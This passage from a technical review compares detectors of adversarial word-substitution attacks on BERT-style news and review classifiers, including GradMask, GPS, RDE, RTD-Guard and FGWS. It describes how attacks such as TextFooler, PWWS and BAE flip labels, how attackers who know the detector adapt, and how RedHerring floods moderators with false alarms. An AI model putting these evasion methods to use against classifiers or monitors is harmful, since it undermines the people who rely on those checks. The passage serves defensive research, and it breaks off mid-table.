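In the other control, Moon and colleagues left out the squaring, and the AUROC on news fell from 95.3% to 77.4%. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so it can affect the AUROC only where the change in confidence is negative. Masking the word with the largest gradient must therefore have made the classifier more confident in the wrong label for a sizeable share of the altered stories, perhaps a fifth, judging by the size of the gap. In those stories, the wrong label did not depend on that word. The classifier's confidence was unstable, and masking could raise or lower it.

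Results from a much simpler detector support this reading. It flags texts on which the classifier has low confidence, without masking any words. Against PWWS on AG News, with RoBERTa as the classifier, it had an AUROC of 94.4%, and Moon and colleagues got 95.7% with GradMask. Masking helped more when the detectors had to catch 95% of the altered stories. At that setting, the simple detector also flagged 24.6% of ordinary stories, and GradMask flagged 9.3%. On short film reviews, the simple detector had the higher AUROC, 87.9% to 85.5%. Low confidence is enough to detect many altered texts because most attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just past the boundary between two classes.

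GradMask also flags suspicious words, but it often misses the changed ones. In news stories, the five words it ranked highest included 49% of the changed words for RoBERTa and 32% for DistilBERT. These figures are low partly because five words can include at most half of the changes in a story with ten changed words. GradMask can still detect an altered story without locating most of the changed words.

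### Combining several gradient methods

TextShield, whose derivation linking attacks to salience assumes continuous embeddings, also includes a working detector. Shen and colleagues compute the salience of every word in four ways:

- The plain gradient of the predicted label's probability.
- Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and compares it with a neutral input.
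- Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path from an all-zero embedding to the word's own embedding.

Each method produces one list of scores per text. An LSTM reads each list in word order and predicts whether the text is altered, and a final layer combines the four predictions. The detector uses only the gradients, with no masking, unlike WDR. It takes about 60 milliseconds per batch of eight texts, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT itself.

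Shen and colleagues trained TextShield on successful attacks, leaving out the attack they were testing. On BERT and AG News, it reached an F1 of 92.2 against PWWS and 95.1 against TextFooler. They list 90.1 and 94.0 for WDR and say these figures come from the original work. But that work reports 92.5 for PWWS with BERT on news stories, which would mean TextShield has no lead on this attack.

The four methods seem to capture somewhat different information. Shen and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network, not BERT. When they removed one method at a time from the full system, accuracy on altered news stories fell by 2.5 to 8.9 points, depending on the method and the attack. The plain gradient was the most useful method.

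The full system also tries to repair the texts it flags. It replaces words that have high plain-gradient scores with their most common synonyms and classifies the result. On AG News, this raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's texts from 45.5% to 89.5%, while accuracy on ordinary stories fell from 94.6% to 94.0%. Choosing the words by salience helped less than might be expected. Replacing nouns and verbs regardless of salience gave an accuracy on altered texts only 6 to 7 points lower. Like other defences that swap in similar words, the repair would probably not remove the evidence of a planted topic word, because a synonym points to the same topic.

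### Refilling the masked word

A masked text is itself unnatural, so some of the classifier's reaction may be a response to the mask. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by filling the gap again. Their detector masks one word, has RoBERTa propose the three most likely words for that place, and runs the classifier on each of the three refilled texts. After doing this for all the chosen words, it computes:

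S = (number of refilled texts with a new label) / (3 × number of words in the text)

An ordinary story should keep its label when a likely word replaces one of its words, so S should be close to zero. In an altered story, replacing a planted word with a likely one should often restore the original label. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attacks pushing a text away from ordinary writing, and to RoBERTa moving it back because it was trained on ordinary writing.

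The complete version, MLMD, refills every word, so a 43-word story takes 43 runs of RoBERTa and 129 of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that most of this work was unnecessary. In news stories that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, 46% of the words never changed the label when refilled, and 70% changed it for at most one of the three proposals. The faster version, GradMLMD, therefore refills only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, which means 13 words and 39 classifier runs for the same story.

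The gradient is a decent guide to which words can be skipped. On average, 86% of the words it set aside were also unimportant by the full test. But choosing at random would have been right at least 70% of the time, since at least 70% of all words were unimportant.

The researchers compared the detectors on BERT and AG News, using 500 ordinary and 500 altered stories per attack. The TextBugger and DeepWordBug attacks mainly change characters inside words. The figures are F1 scores.

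| Detector | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 95.9 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 90.3 |
| GradMask | 95.5 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| MLMD (every word) | 96.1 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| GradMLMD (top 30%) | 96.2 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| GradMLMD without refilling | 90.5 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

Skipping 70% of the words made almost no difference. GradMLMD's gain over WDR and GradMask on the two word-level attacks is also small, about one point, or ten of the 1,000 texts. Refilling gives GradMLMD this lead. Without it, the detector scored below both WDR and GradMask on all four attacks.

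The score is weak at detecting one-word flips because it divides by the length of the text. If an attack changes nine words of a 43-word story and refilling any of them restores the label, S can reach 27/129, or 0.21. With only one planted word in an otherwise stable story, S can't exceed 3/129, or 0.02, which is close to the value for ordinary stories. A high score doesn't reflect influence alone, because refilling also tests whether a word fits its context.

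### Measuring the shift inside the model

The detectors so far watch the classifier's output. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* instead measures how far masking a word moves the model's internal representation of the text. It works in five steps:

1. Run the text through the classifier and average the final lists of numbers for all its word pieces. This average is the text's embedding, e(x).
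2. Give each word a gradient score, using the loss for the predicted label, and pick the K words with the highest scores. K is 20 in the main tests.
3. Mask these words one at a time and compute the new embedding, e(x with word i masked).
4. Compute the sensitivity of each masked word: s(i) = 1 − cos[e(x), e(x with word i masked)]
5. Write down two numbers for every word in the text, its sensitivity and its gradient score, with zeros for the words outside the top K. A small LSTM that reads the text in both directions takes this trace and decides whether the text is altered.

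The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, so a sensitivity of 0 means masking the word changed nothing. In an example from the work, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original gives 0.014.

The researchers tested the detector on AG News and two sets of reviews, using the attacks TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. The classifiers were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, so none of the results are for BERT itself. For each combination, the researchers trained the detector on 5,000 texts, half of them altered, and tested it on 1,000. They included only attacks that changed the label.

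They also compared four ways of choosing the 20 words. Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM combines attention weights with their gradients. As a control, they picked words at random. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa on AG News, where guessing would give 50%:

| Choice of words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
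| Attention rollout | 71.4% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Grad-SAM | 78.8% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| Gradient score | 84.5% | 88.7% | 89.5% |

The detector made 113 errors on the 1,000 TextFooler texts with gradient ranking and 225 with random choice. Over all 18 combinations, its average accuracy was 88.5% with gradient ranking and 77.5% with random choice. Accuracy with gradient ranking was below 85% in five combinations, and the lowest was 75.5%, for BERT-Attack on long film reviews with DeBERTa.

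The number of masked words had little effect on performance. Against BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate salience method, didn't help either. It reached at most 82.3% accuracy on TextFooler's news texts for RoBERTa, even with 100 steps per text.

GPS needs the classifier's weights and altered texts for training. The researchers suggest that a defender without the weights could take the gradients from a substitute model, but the method would still need the classifier's embeddings or a stand-in for them.

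### Salient words or an unstable text?

The random control also produced a surprising result. Averaged over the 18 combinations, masking a word moved the embedding about twice as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones, and it hardly mattered which words the researchers masked:

| Choice of words | Sensitivity, ordinary texts | Sensitivity, altered texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
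| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

The classifier's prediction on an altered text is therefore sensitive to changes throughout the text, including at words the attack left alone. This agrees with the altered film review, where masking the untouched word "absolutely" removed most of the margin. A defender can observe this instability without knowing which words are salient, and randomly chosen words are enough to detect about three quarters of the texts correctly.

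Yet gradient ranking added 11 points of accuracy on TextFooler's news texts, so the gradients must contain information that the average sensitivity doesn't. The researchers favour the explanation that gradients direct the masking to the changed words, whose individual sensitivities stand out. They tested this by comparing how well each method ranked the changed words with how well it detected attacks. They measured ranking with NDCG, which is high when the changed words are near the top of the list.

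On AG News, detectors that were better at finding the changed words also tended to be better at detecting attacks. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when both rank the results in the same order, was 0.90 across 24 results (four ways of choosing words, three attacks and two classifiers). It was 0.72 on Yelp reviews. On IMDb's long film reviews it was only 0.26, which could easily be chance, so finding the changed words made no clear difference there.

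Results with randomly chosen words show that detection can succeed without finding the changed words. In a 215-word film review, 20 random words include any given changed word only 9% of the time, but the detector using them still classified 84.6% of the TextFooler texts correctly with RoBERTa. In an average news story, 20 random words include a given changed word almost half the time. Random choice is therefore a fairly strong baseline on news, but it would still miss a single planted word in more than half of the stories.

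The correlation on news doesn't prove that finding the influential words improves detection, because GPS uses the gradients to choose which words to mask and also includes their sizes in the trace that the LSTM reads. In the random version, every chosen word gets a score of 1, so that column of the trace gives the LSTM no information. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the sizes of the gradients and not from masking better words.

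The sizes of the gradient scores should help detection because they partly reflect the classifier's confidence, which by itself separates most altered news stories from ordinary ones. With two classes, every gradient score contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the confidence. This factor is 0.02 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.40 at 0.60, so the scores are about 20 times larger at the lower confidence, other things being equal. TextShield uses only gradients and masks no words. In the same tests, a rebuilt version of it got 89.3% on TextFooler's news texts for RoBERTa, slightly more than GPS.

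A fairer control would mask random words but keep the true gradient scores in the trace, or mask the top words and leave the scores out. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* reports neither, so the salient words themselves could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the 11 points.

When a one-word attack flips the label by adding a misleading word, such as "Linux" in a business story, a detector that masks each word in turn will find one strongly negative score, even if the other words react normally. When the flip comes from removing a word the classifier relied on, masking the substitute doesn't bring back the original label. But the story may sit just past the decision boundary, where masking any one of many untouched words can restore the label. WDR or GPS could still flag the story because its label is unstable, rather than because of the substitute. An ordinary story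 that falls between Business and Sci/Tech would produce much the same pattern.

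## Detectors that look for out-of-place words

In an AG News story about an email scam, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed a BERT classifier's label for the story from Sci/Tech to World. A reader can tell that something is wrong with those words without knowing anything about the classifier. Several detectors likewise look for unusual words or texts, regardless of how much the words affect the classifier's decision.

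### Rare words

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) attacked RoBERTa models that classify film reviews and compared how often the replaced words and their substitutes occur in the training data. On long reviews, a typical word that PWWS replaced occurred about 990 times and a typical substitute about 150 times, leaving out substitutes that never occurred. On short reviews, the substitutes were about half as frequent as the words they replaced.

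A control that replaced random words with random synonyms produced a larger drop in frequency, from about 2,000 occurrences to about 80, so the attacks' search for damaging words doesn't explain this difference. Most words in running text are common, and most of their synonyms are less common, so any program that takes substitutes from a synonym list will tend to put in rarer words.

Mozes and colleagues built a detector called FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) on this finding:

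1. Find every word whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold.
2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. Put in the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on the new text. Flag the original if confidence in its predicted label has fallen by more than a second threshold, which Mozes and colleagues set so that at most 10% of ordinary validation texts raise an alarm.

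In the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56% confidence. FGWS restored both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. But FGWS also flagged an unaltered review that mentions the skateboarder Tony Hawk, after replacing his name with "kevin pitch" and "techno" with "music" changed the label. News stories are full of names and technical terms, so they may cause similar false alarms.

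FGWS is poorly suited to label flips caused by a planted topic word. "Linux" is probably common enough in Sci/Tech training stories to stay above the frequency threshold. Even if it fell below, FGWS would replace it with its most common neighbour, probably another technology word, and the wrong label would remain.

### Improbable texts

Perplexity scoring tests the whole text. A language model such as GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the detector combines these probabilities:

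perplexity = exp(−[log p(1) + … + log p(n)] / n)

Here p(i) is the probability of word i, and n is the number of words. A high value means the text is unlikely, so the detector flags it. This method doesn't use the classifier.

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a single odd word has little effect on it. Suppose each planted word is a thousand times less probable than the word it replaced, and the other probabilities stay the same. In a 43-word story, nine planted words multiply the perplexity by 4.2, but one multiplies it by only 1.17. Perplexity probably varies by more than that between ordinary stories.

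A detector can also learn what altered text looks like. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (2022) describes a classifier trained first on artificially modified text and then on adversarial examples. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) found that a general anomaly detector could also recognise unknown types of attack. When they limited attacks to texts with a low anomaly score, success rates fell sharply. They concluded that language models are more robust than earlier attacks suggested. However, as with strict rules on synonyms, some of the fall may have occurred because the attacks had few substitutes to try.

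### Unusual representations

A text can also look unusual inside the classifier. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, describe a detector called RDE (robust density estimation). It compares the classifier's representation of a text with those of training texts that have the same label. On AG News, it works as follows:

1. Run 8,000 training stories through the classifier and save the 768 numbers that it computes for each story just before the scoring layer.
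2. Reduce these to 100 numbers per story with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most.
3. For each class, fit a bell-shaped distribution to the stories. The fitting method uses only the most tightly clustered half or so of them, so that outliers don't distort the result.
4. For a new story, compute how likely its representation is under the distribution for its predicted class, and flag the story if the likelihood is low.

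The likelihood is proportional to:

exp[−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

In this formula, z is the story's list of 100 numbers, μ is the average for the class, and Σ is a table of how widely the class spreads in each direction. The reduction in step 2 is necessary because many of the 768 numbers are nearly redundant, so some directions have almost no spread. Inverting Σ turns small errors in those directions into huge ones. On AG News stories altered by TextFooler, the AUROC was 93.5% when the distributions were fitted to all 768 numbers and every story, 97.1% with the reduction alone, and 96.9% when the fitting also left out the outliers. Leaving out the outliers didn't help here, though it did on most other data.

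RDE needs the classifier's weights and training texts, but no examples of attacks. It doesn't examine individual words, so a story made entirely of ordinary words can still score as unusual. Altered stories tend to lie just past the boundary between two classes, where there are few training stories.

### How RTD-Guard works

*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, goes back to individual words but uses ELECTRA, a model that has already learned to find replaced ones. During ELECTRA's pre-training, a generator masks about 15% of the word pieces in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A discriminator then labels every piece as original or replaced. An attacker replaces words much as the generator does, but chooses ones that matter to the classifier instead of choosing at random.

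The detector uses the discriminator without any further training:

1. Run the text through the discriminator, which gives each word piece a probability of being a replacement.
2. Mask the five pieces with the highest probabilities, all at once.
3. Run the classifier on the original text and on the masked text, and compute S = [p(y* | x) − p(y* | masked x)]², where y* is the label predicted for the original text.
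4. Flag the text if S is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in GradMask, which masks the words with the largest gradients. The two detectors differ mainly in how they choose the words. RTD-Guard needs no gradients, so it works on a classifier that returns only labels and confidence scores.

In the email-scam story, the classifier labelled the altered text World with a confidence of 0.54. The discriminator flagged "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with the unaltered headline word "chief". With these masked, the classifier gave Sci/Tech a probability of 0.96, so World had at most 0.04. S was therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold. In a sports story with eleven changed words, masking five of them was enough to raise the probability of Sports to 0.98.

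RTD-Guard runs the classifier only twice per text, compared with 44 times for WDR on a 43-word story. But its discriminator has 335 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. On 2,444 AG News texts, RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, and the classifier alone took 8.9. RDE took 63.9 seconds, GradMask 168.3 and WDR 384.1. The GradMask figure looks too high for a method that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, so the implementation was probably inefficient. Using a discriminator with 14 million parameters cut RTD-Guard's time to 28.8 seconds but lowered its AUROC against TextFooler from 98.4% to 97.7%.

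The developers also tried replacing the suspicious words with an unknown-word marker, deleting them, and having a language model refill them. AUROC on news changed by at most 1.3 points. They conclude that finding the right words matters much more than how the detector neutralises them.

### The comparison on AG News

RTD-Guard's developers compared seven detectors for a BERT classifier, using the altered texts that Yoo and colleagues published with RDE. One of the four attacks, TF-adj, is TextFooler with the stricter rules that Morris and colleagues proposed. MLE is a simpler version of RDE that also fits a distribution for each class, but it doesn't reduce the 768 numbers to fewer or leave out the outliers. The table gives the AUROC for AG News.

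| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| MLE | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| GradMask | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| WDR | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

Perplexity and FGWS detect TextFooler and PWWS attacks reasonably well but BAE and TF-adj attacks poorly. BAE takes its substitutes from a language model, so they tend to fit the sentence and needn't be rare. TF-adj accepts only very close substitutes. With each detector set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary stories, perplexity caught 23.0% of the stories altered by BAE, FGWS caught 65.0%, and RTD-Guard caught 98.1%.

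RTD-Guard does well against BAE, even though BAE's words fit their context, because ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on similar replacements. ELECTRA's generator, like BAE, fills gaps with words that are probable under a language model. RTD-Guard may do less well on substitutes chosen in other ways, although its results for PWWS, which uses WordNet, were just as good.

The differences among the top detectors are small compared with how much results vary between tests. Yoo and colleagues got 73.0% for perplexity against BAE on the same collection, not 66.3%. They got 96.9% for RDE against BAE and 97.5% against TF-adj. By those figures, RTD-Guard leads by less than a point on BAE and not at all on TF-adj. The TF-adj results also come from at most a few hundred altered stories, because that attack succeeded on only about 5% of the texts. Zhang and colleagues also found FGWS weaker than WDR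 on news, with F1 scores of 86.8 and 97.1 against TextFooler. They didn't test RTD-Guard, and the RTD-Guard comparison doesn't include their refilling detectors.

GradMask's 94.5% against BAE is far above the 75.3% that Moon and colleagues reported for the same attack, possibly because the two tests used different kinds of ordinary stories. Moon and colleagues compared each altered story with its own original, which may itself be close to a boundary between topics when the attack is weak. In the main version of Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the ordinary stories come from a separate sample, and most of them are probably far from any boundary. Every detector that uses the classifier may therefore look better on this benchmark, partly because it detects whether a story is close to a boundary.

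### Influence or oddness as the signal

The RTD-Guard paper gives two reasons for preferring oddness to salience. The first is that the attacker and the defender rank words under different labels. The attacker starts from the original headline and looks for words that support Business. The defender receives the altered headline, which the classifier has labelled Sci/Tech, and can only measure which words affect that label. The defender's ranking may therefore not identify the words the attacker chose.

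This matters most when the attack flips the label by removing a salient word, since the substitute may be neutral. When the attack flips the label by adding a salient word, the change of label can help the defender, because the planted word supports the new label.

The second reason concerns false alarms on ordinary text. In an unaltered business story, the words with the largest gradients are real topic words such as "profit" and "earnings". Masking several of them at once removes much of the evidence for the correct label, so confidence falls and the detector flags the story. The developers call this signal entanglement, because a large gradient can reflect either an attacker's influence or a word's real importance. The words the discriminator scores as least natural in ordinary text are typically names, rare terms and connecting words, and masking these should do less harm. In news, though,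 a company or team name can be strong evidence of the topic.

To test this, they increased the number of masked words. GradMask's F1 fell noticeably, mainly because it wrongly flagged more ordinary texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or improved. In the main comparison, GradMask therefore masked one word, or two for TF-adj, and RTD-Guard masked five.

GPS seems to point the other way, because gradient ranking located the changed words better than any other method tested. In Yelp reviews with up to six changed words, the top 20 words by gradient included more than 80% of the changed ones. Twenty random words from an average 157-word review would include about 13%. Like GradMask, GPS computes its gradients under the predicted, false label, so the change of label doesn't stop gradients from finding most of the changed words. But the two experiments measured different things:

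| | RTD-Guard | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings compared | ELECTRA discriminator, gradient | Gradient, Grad-SAM, attention, random |
| Masking | Several words at once | One word at a time |
| Main measurement | How well the change in confidence separates altered from ordinary texts | How high the changed words rank, and how accurate detection is |
| Classifier | BERT | RoBERTa and DeBERTa |
| Trained on altered texts | No | Yes |

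The results are compatible because gradients can rank changed words highly in altered texts and still rank real topic words highly in ordinary ones. This causes few problems for GPS because GPS masks one word at a time, which leaves the other topic words in place, and uses a trained network to tell the two patterns apart. The evidence against salience is therefore strongest for detectors that mask several words together and apply a simple threshold.

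Neither experiment compares how well the two signals find changed words. GPS doesn't include a language model among its rankings. RTD-Guard gives examples in which the discriminator finds changed words, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or test masking five words at random. GPS found that randomly chosen words also caused about twice as much movement in altered texts as in ordinary ones, so some of RTD-Guard's success may come from the general instability of altered texts rather than its choice of words.

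Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, though on sentiment and abuse, not news. They trained one program to mark altered words using BERT's representation of each word in context, and another using the internal activity of the attacked classifier. The first reached an F1 of 74% and the second 63%, compared with 53% for random guessing. The first had an advantage because it learned from word-by-word labels, while the second learned only whether whole texts were altered. The second tended to be right about the words it flagged, but it missed more altered words. The first did badly on a tweet full of user names and links, where unusual words are normal.

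The two signals may work best together. Xie, Brophy and colleagues, in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, collected 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. They trained detectors on BERT's representation of the text, then added surface properties such as word length, then the probability of each word under a language model, and finally the classifier's own outputs, activations and gradients. Detectors with all of this information did best in nearly every case, beating the BERT-only detectors by an average of 8% with a linear model and 13% with an ensemble of decision trees.

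The two signals could miss different one-word flips. "Retailer's profit climbs as online sales beat forecasts" is a natural headline, so a model that looks for replaced words is unlikely to pick out "online". RTD-Guard could still flag the headline if masking other words upset the classifier's decision. A salience method should find "online" because it is the main evidence for Sci/Tech. If the attacker instead replaces "as" with "Linux", both signals should work. SP-Attack favours fluent flips, so it mostly avoids such swaps. None of the four attacks in the AG News comparison is limited to one word, so the comparison doesn't show which signal would catch more one-word flips.

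## How detectors fare under harder conditions

On AG News, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of the stories that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of ordinary stories. The test had about as many altered stories as ordinary ones, left out attacks that failed to change the label, and used a well-known attack. In a working news classifier, altered stories would probably make up a much smaller share of the input and come from methods the detector's designers had not tried.

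### When few stories are altered

An alarm is only useful if it is usually correct. Let t be the share of altered stories that the detector catches, f the share of ordinary stories that it flags, and b the share of incoming stories that someone has altered. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = t × b / [t × b + f × (1 − b)]

If one story in a thousand is altered, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 altered stories and 99,900 ordinary ones. A detector with RTD-Guard's figures catches 97 or 98 of the altered stories and flags 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct. The table keeps the detection rate t at 97.5% and varies the share of altered stories and the false-alarm rate.

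| Altered stories | Correct alarms, f = 10% | Correct alarms, f = 2% | Correct alarms, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 33% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 49% |

A false-alarm rate of about 2% is realistic for some detectors. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports that rate on unaltered text for a detector trained together with the classifier. But the same detector catches fewer attacks on AG News than on other data, so a smaller share of its alarms on news would be correct than the table shows. A rate of 0.1% is much harder to establish. It would mean only seven or eight false alarms on the 7,600 stories in the AG News test set, and *RTD-Guard* gives no detection rate for any false-alarm rate below 10%.

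Yoo and colleagues, who built RDE and the benchmark that RTD-Guard uses, measured part of this effect. In their main test, they chose the numbers of ordinary and altered stories to be about equal. In a second test, they attacked a sample of stories and kept the whole sample as the ordinary stories, so an attack that rarely succeeded contributed few altered ones. These are RDE's results for BERT on AG News:

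| Attack | Attack success rate | F1, equal numbers | F1, second test | AUROC, equal numbers | AUROC, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 93.2 | 91.9 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| PWWS | 57% | 89.3 | 86.2 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| BAE | 14% | 93.7 | 69.9 | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| TF-adj | 5% | 95.4 | 47.4 | 97.5% | 96.6% |

RDE separated altered stories from ordinary ones almost as well in the second test, but its F1 against TF-adj halved. By these figures, with roughly one altered story for every 20 ordinary ones, only about three in ten of the stories it flagged were altered. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one altered story with one ordinary story at a time, so the ratio between them doesn't affect it.

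Accuracy can also hide poor detection when altered texts are rare. If one story in a thousand is altered, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *Alert-ME* (2023) therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered texts flagged and the share of unaltered texts not flagged. On AG News stories classified by RoBERTa, its detector had an accuracy of 95.5% but a balanced accuracy of 86.4%.

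Yoo and colleagues also ran a test that counted failed attacks, as well as successful ones, as altered stories. RDE's AUROC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which fail on most news stories. Some failed attempts are almost identical to the original, so a detector has little to find. Missing them does no harm if only the label matters, but it could matter to someone who collects texts to measure public opinion.

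### More attacks and different ordinary texts

Detectors did less well in a broader benchmark. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) ran nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for AG News and two sets of film reviews, repeating each test with ten random draws of texts. Like RDE, the paper's own detector, LAROUSSE, flags texts whose internal representations lie far from those of training texts with the same label. The table gives averages for BERT over all the attacks and datasets.

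| Detector | AUROC | Ordinary texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of altered ones |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.1% | 58.4% |
| Distance from the class average, last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% |
| Distance from the class average, class scores | 90.1% | 32.3% |
| LAROUSSE | 92.0% | 32.1% |

Even with an AUROC of 92%, the detector flags almost a third of ordinary texts. If one text in ten were altered, about 24% of its alarms would be correct. All the detectors did worst on the short film reviews, so they did better on news than these averages suggest.

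The results also depended on which ordinary texts were drawn. On long film reviews, the false-alarm rate for two of the attacks varied by more than 30 points between random draws. A lead of one or two points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### New attacks, texts and classifiers

Detectors trained on altered texts may learn features specific to one attack program. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* tests for this on Yelp and IMDb reviews by training the GPS detector on texts from one attack and testing it on texts from another. It reports the results as F1 scores.

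| Trained on | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.862 |
| TextFooler | 0.839 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.649 | 0.875 | 0.943 |

The detector trained on DeepWordBug, which edits characters, scored 0.943 on that attack and 0.649 on BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words. With equal numbers of altered and ordinary texts, flagging every text would score 0.667. Part of the drop occurred because BERT-Attack is harder to detect, and even a detector trained on it scored only 0.844. Training on a different kind of attack therefore accounts for about 0.195 of the 0.294 drop. A detector trained on TextFooler did almost as well on BERT-Attack as the one trained on it, so what GPS learns seems to carry over between attacks that replace words.

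The researchers also changed the dataset and the classifier, and ran the same tests on TextShield and Sharp, a detector that measures how steeply the loss can rise around a text. Each cell gives the F1 score under the training conditions, then under the new ones.

| Change | GPS | TextShield | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack | 0.943 → 0.649 | 0.831 → 0.729 | 0.835 → 0.839 |
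| Yelp to IMDb | 0.883 → 0.878 | 0.838 → 0.806 | 0.913 → 0.755 |
| IMDb to Yelp | 0.902 → 0.855 | 0.822 → 0.848 | 0.886 → 0.765 |
| RoBERTa to DeBERTa | 0.886 → 0.827 | 0.835 → 0.822 | 0.835 → 0.758 |
| DeBERTa to RoBERTa | 0.852 → 0.880 | 0.813 → 0.798 | 0.841 → 0.774 |

Sharp, which relies on a fixed threshold, did equally well on a new attack but lost 7 to 16 points when the texts or the classifier changed, probably because the typical steepness changed too. GPS had the opposite weakness and did worse on a new attack. Its results for new datasets are encouraging, but both datasets contain reviews with two classes. AG News appears only in the tests with a new classifier, which pool it with the reviews.

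WDR also handled new attacks well. Mosca and colleagues report that its F1 fell to about 75 on short film reviews, but it still caught most of the altered texts. The extra errors were mainly false alarms, which do more harm than missed attacks when altered texts are rare.

### Attackers who know about the detector

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) points out that earlier tests assumed an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists. In its own experiment, the attacker can query the detector while searching for altered AG News stories that fool a convolutional network. FGWS, a detector that replaces rare words, gave little protection, but the paper's new detector stayed effective. It makes several copies of a text, swaps random words for synonyms in each, and flags the text if the majority label among the copies differs from the original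 prediction. The random swaps probably help because the attacker can't know in advance which words the detector will replace.

Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows only how RDE works. This attacker keeps changing the text until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label, rather than stopping as soon as the label changes. On IMDb reviews that TextFooler altered to fool BERT, this lowered RDE's AUROC from 97.7% to 94.7%. FGWS and perplexity did slightly better against this attacker because the extra changes made the texts odder.

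That trade-off may not apply to a one-word attacker, who can raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label by choosing a different word, without changing more words. If SP-Attack returned the successful swap with the highest confidence in the wrong label, instead of the most fluent one, the altered stories would be farther from the decision boundary, and many detectors work best near that boundary.

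### RedHerring: setting off false alarms

An attacker can also target the detector and leave the classifier alone. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, a study from September 2025, adds words to a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier's label stays correct. Human moderators who check many such alarms may stop trusting the detector or switch it off, which would clear the way for ordinary attacks. RedHerring needs the confidence scores of both models and works as follows:

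1. Remove each word in turn and rank the words by how far the classifier's confidence falls.
2. Put a mask next to the top-ranked word and have a BERT model propose words for the gap.
3. Add the first proposal that makes the detector raise an alarm and leaves the classifier's label unchanged.
4. If no proposal works, add the one that raises the detector's score most, and go on to the next word.

The first step ranks words by deletion score, so salient words guide this attack too, although it leaves them in place. Adding one word was often enough on short film reviews. In a review praising a film's "sweetness largely without stickiness", adding "any" before "stickiness" triggered the WDR detector.

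Rusert tested WDR, FGWS and UAPAD. UAPAD adds the same small disturbance to every text and flags those whose label changes. On AG News, the classifiers were ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, all variants of BERT. The table gives the share of stories flagged, averaged over the three classifiers.

| Detector | Original stories | After RedHerring |
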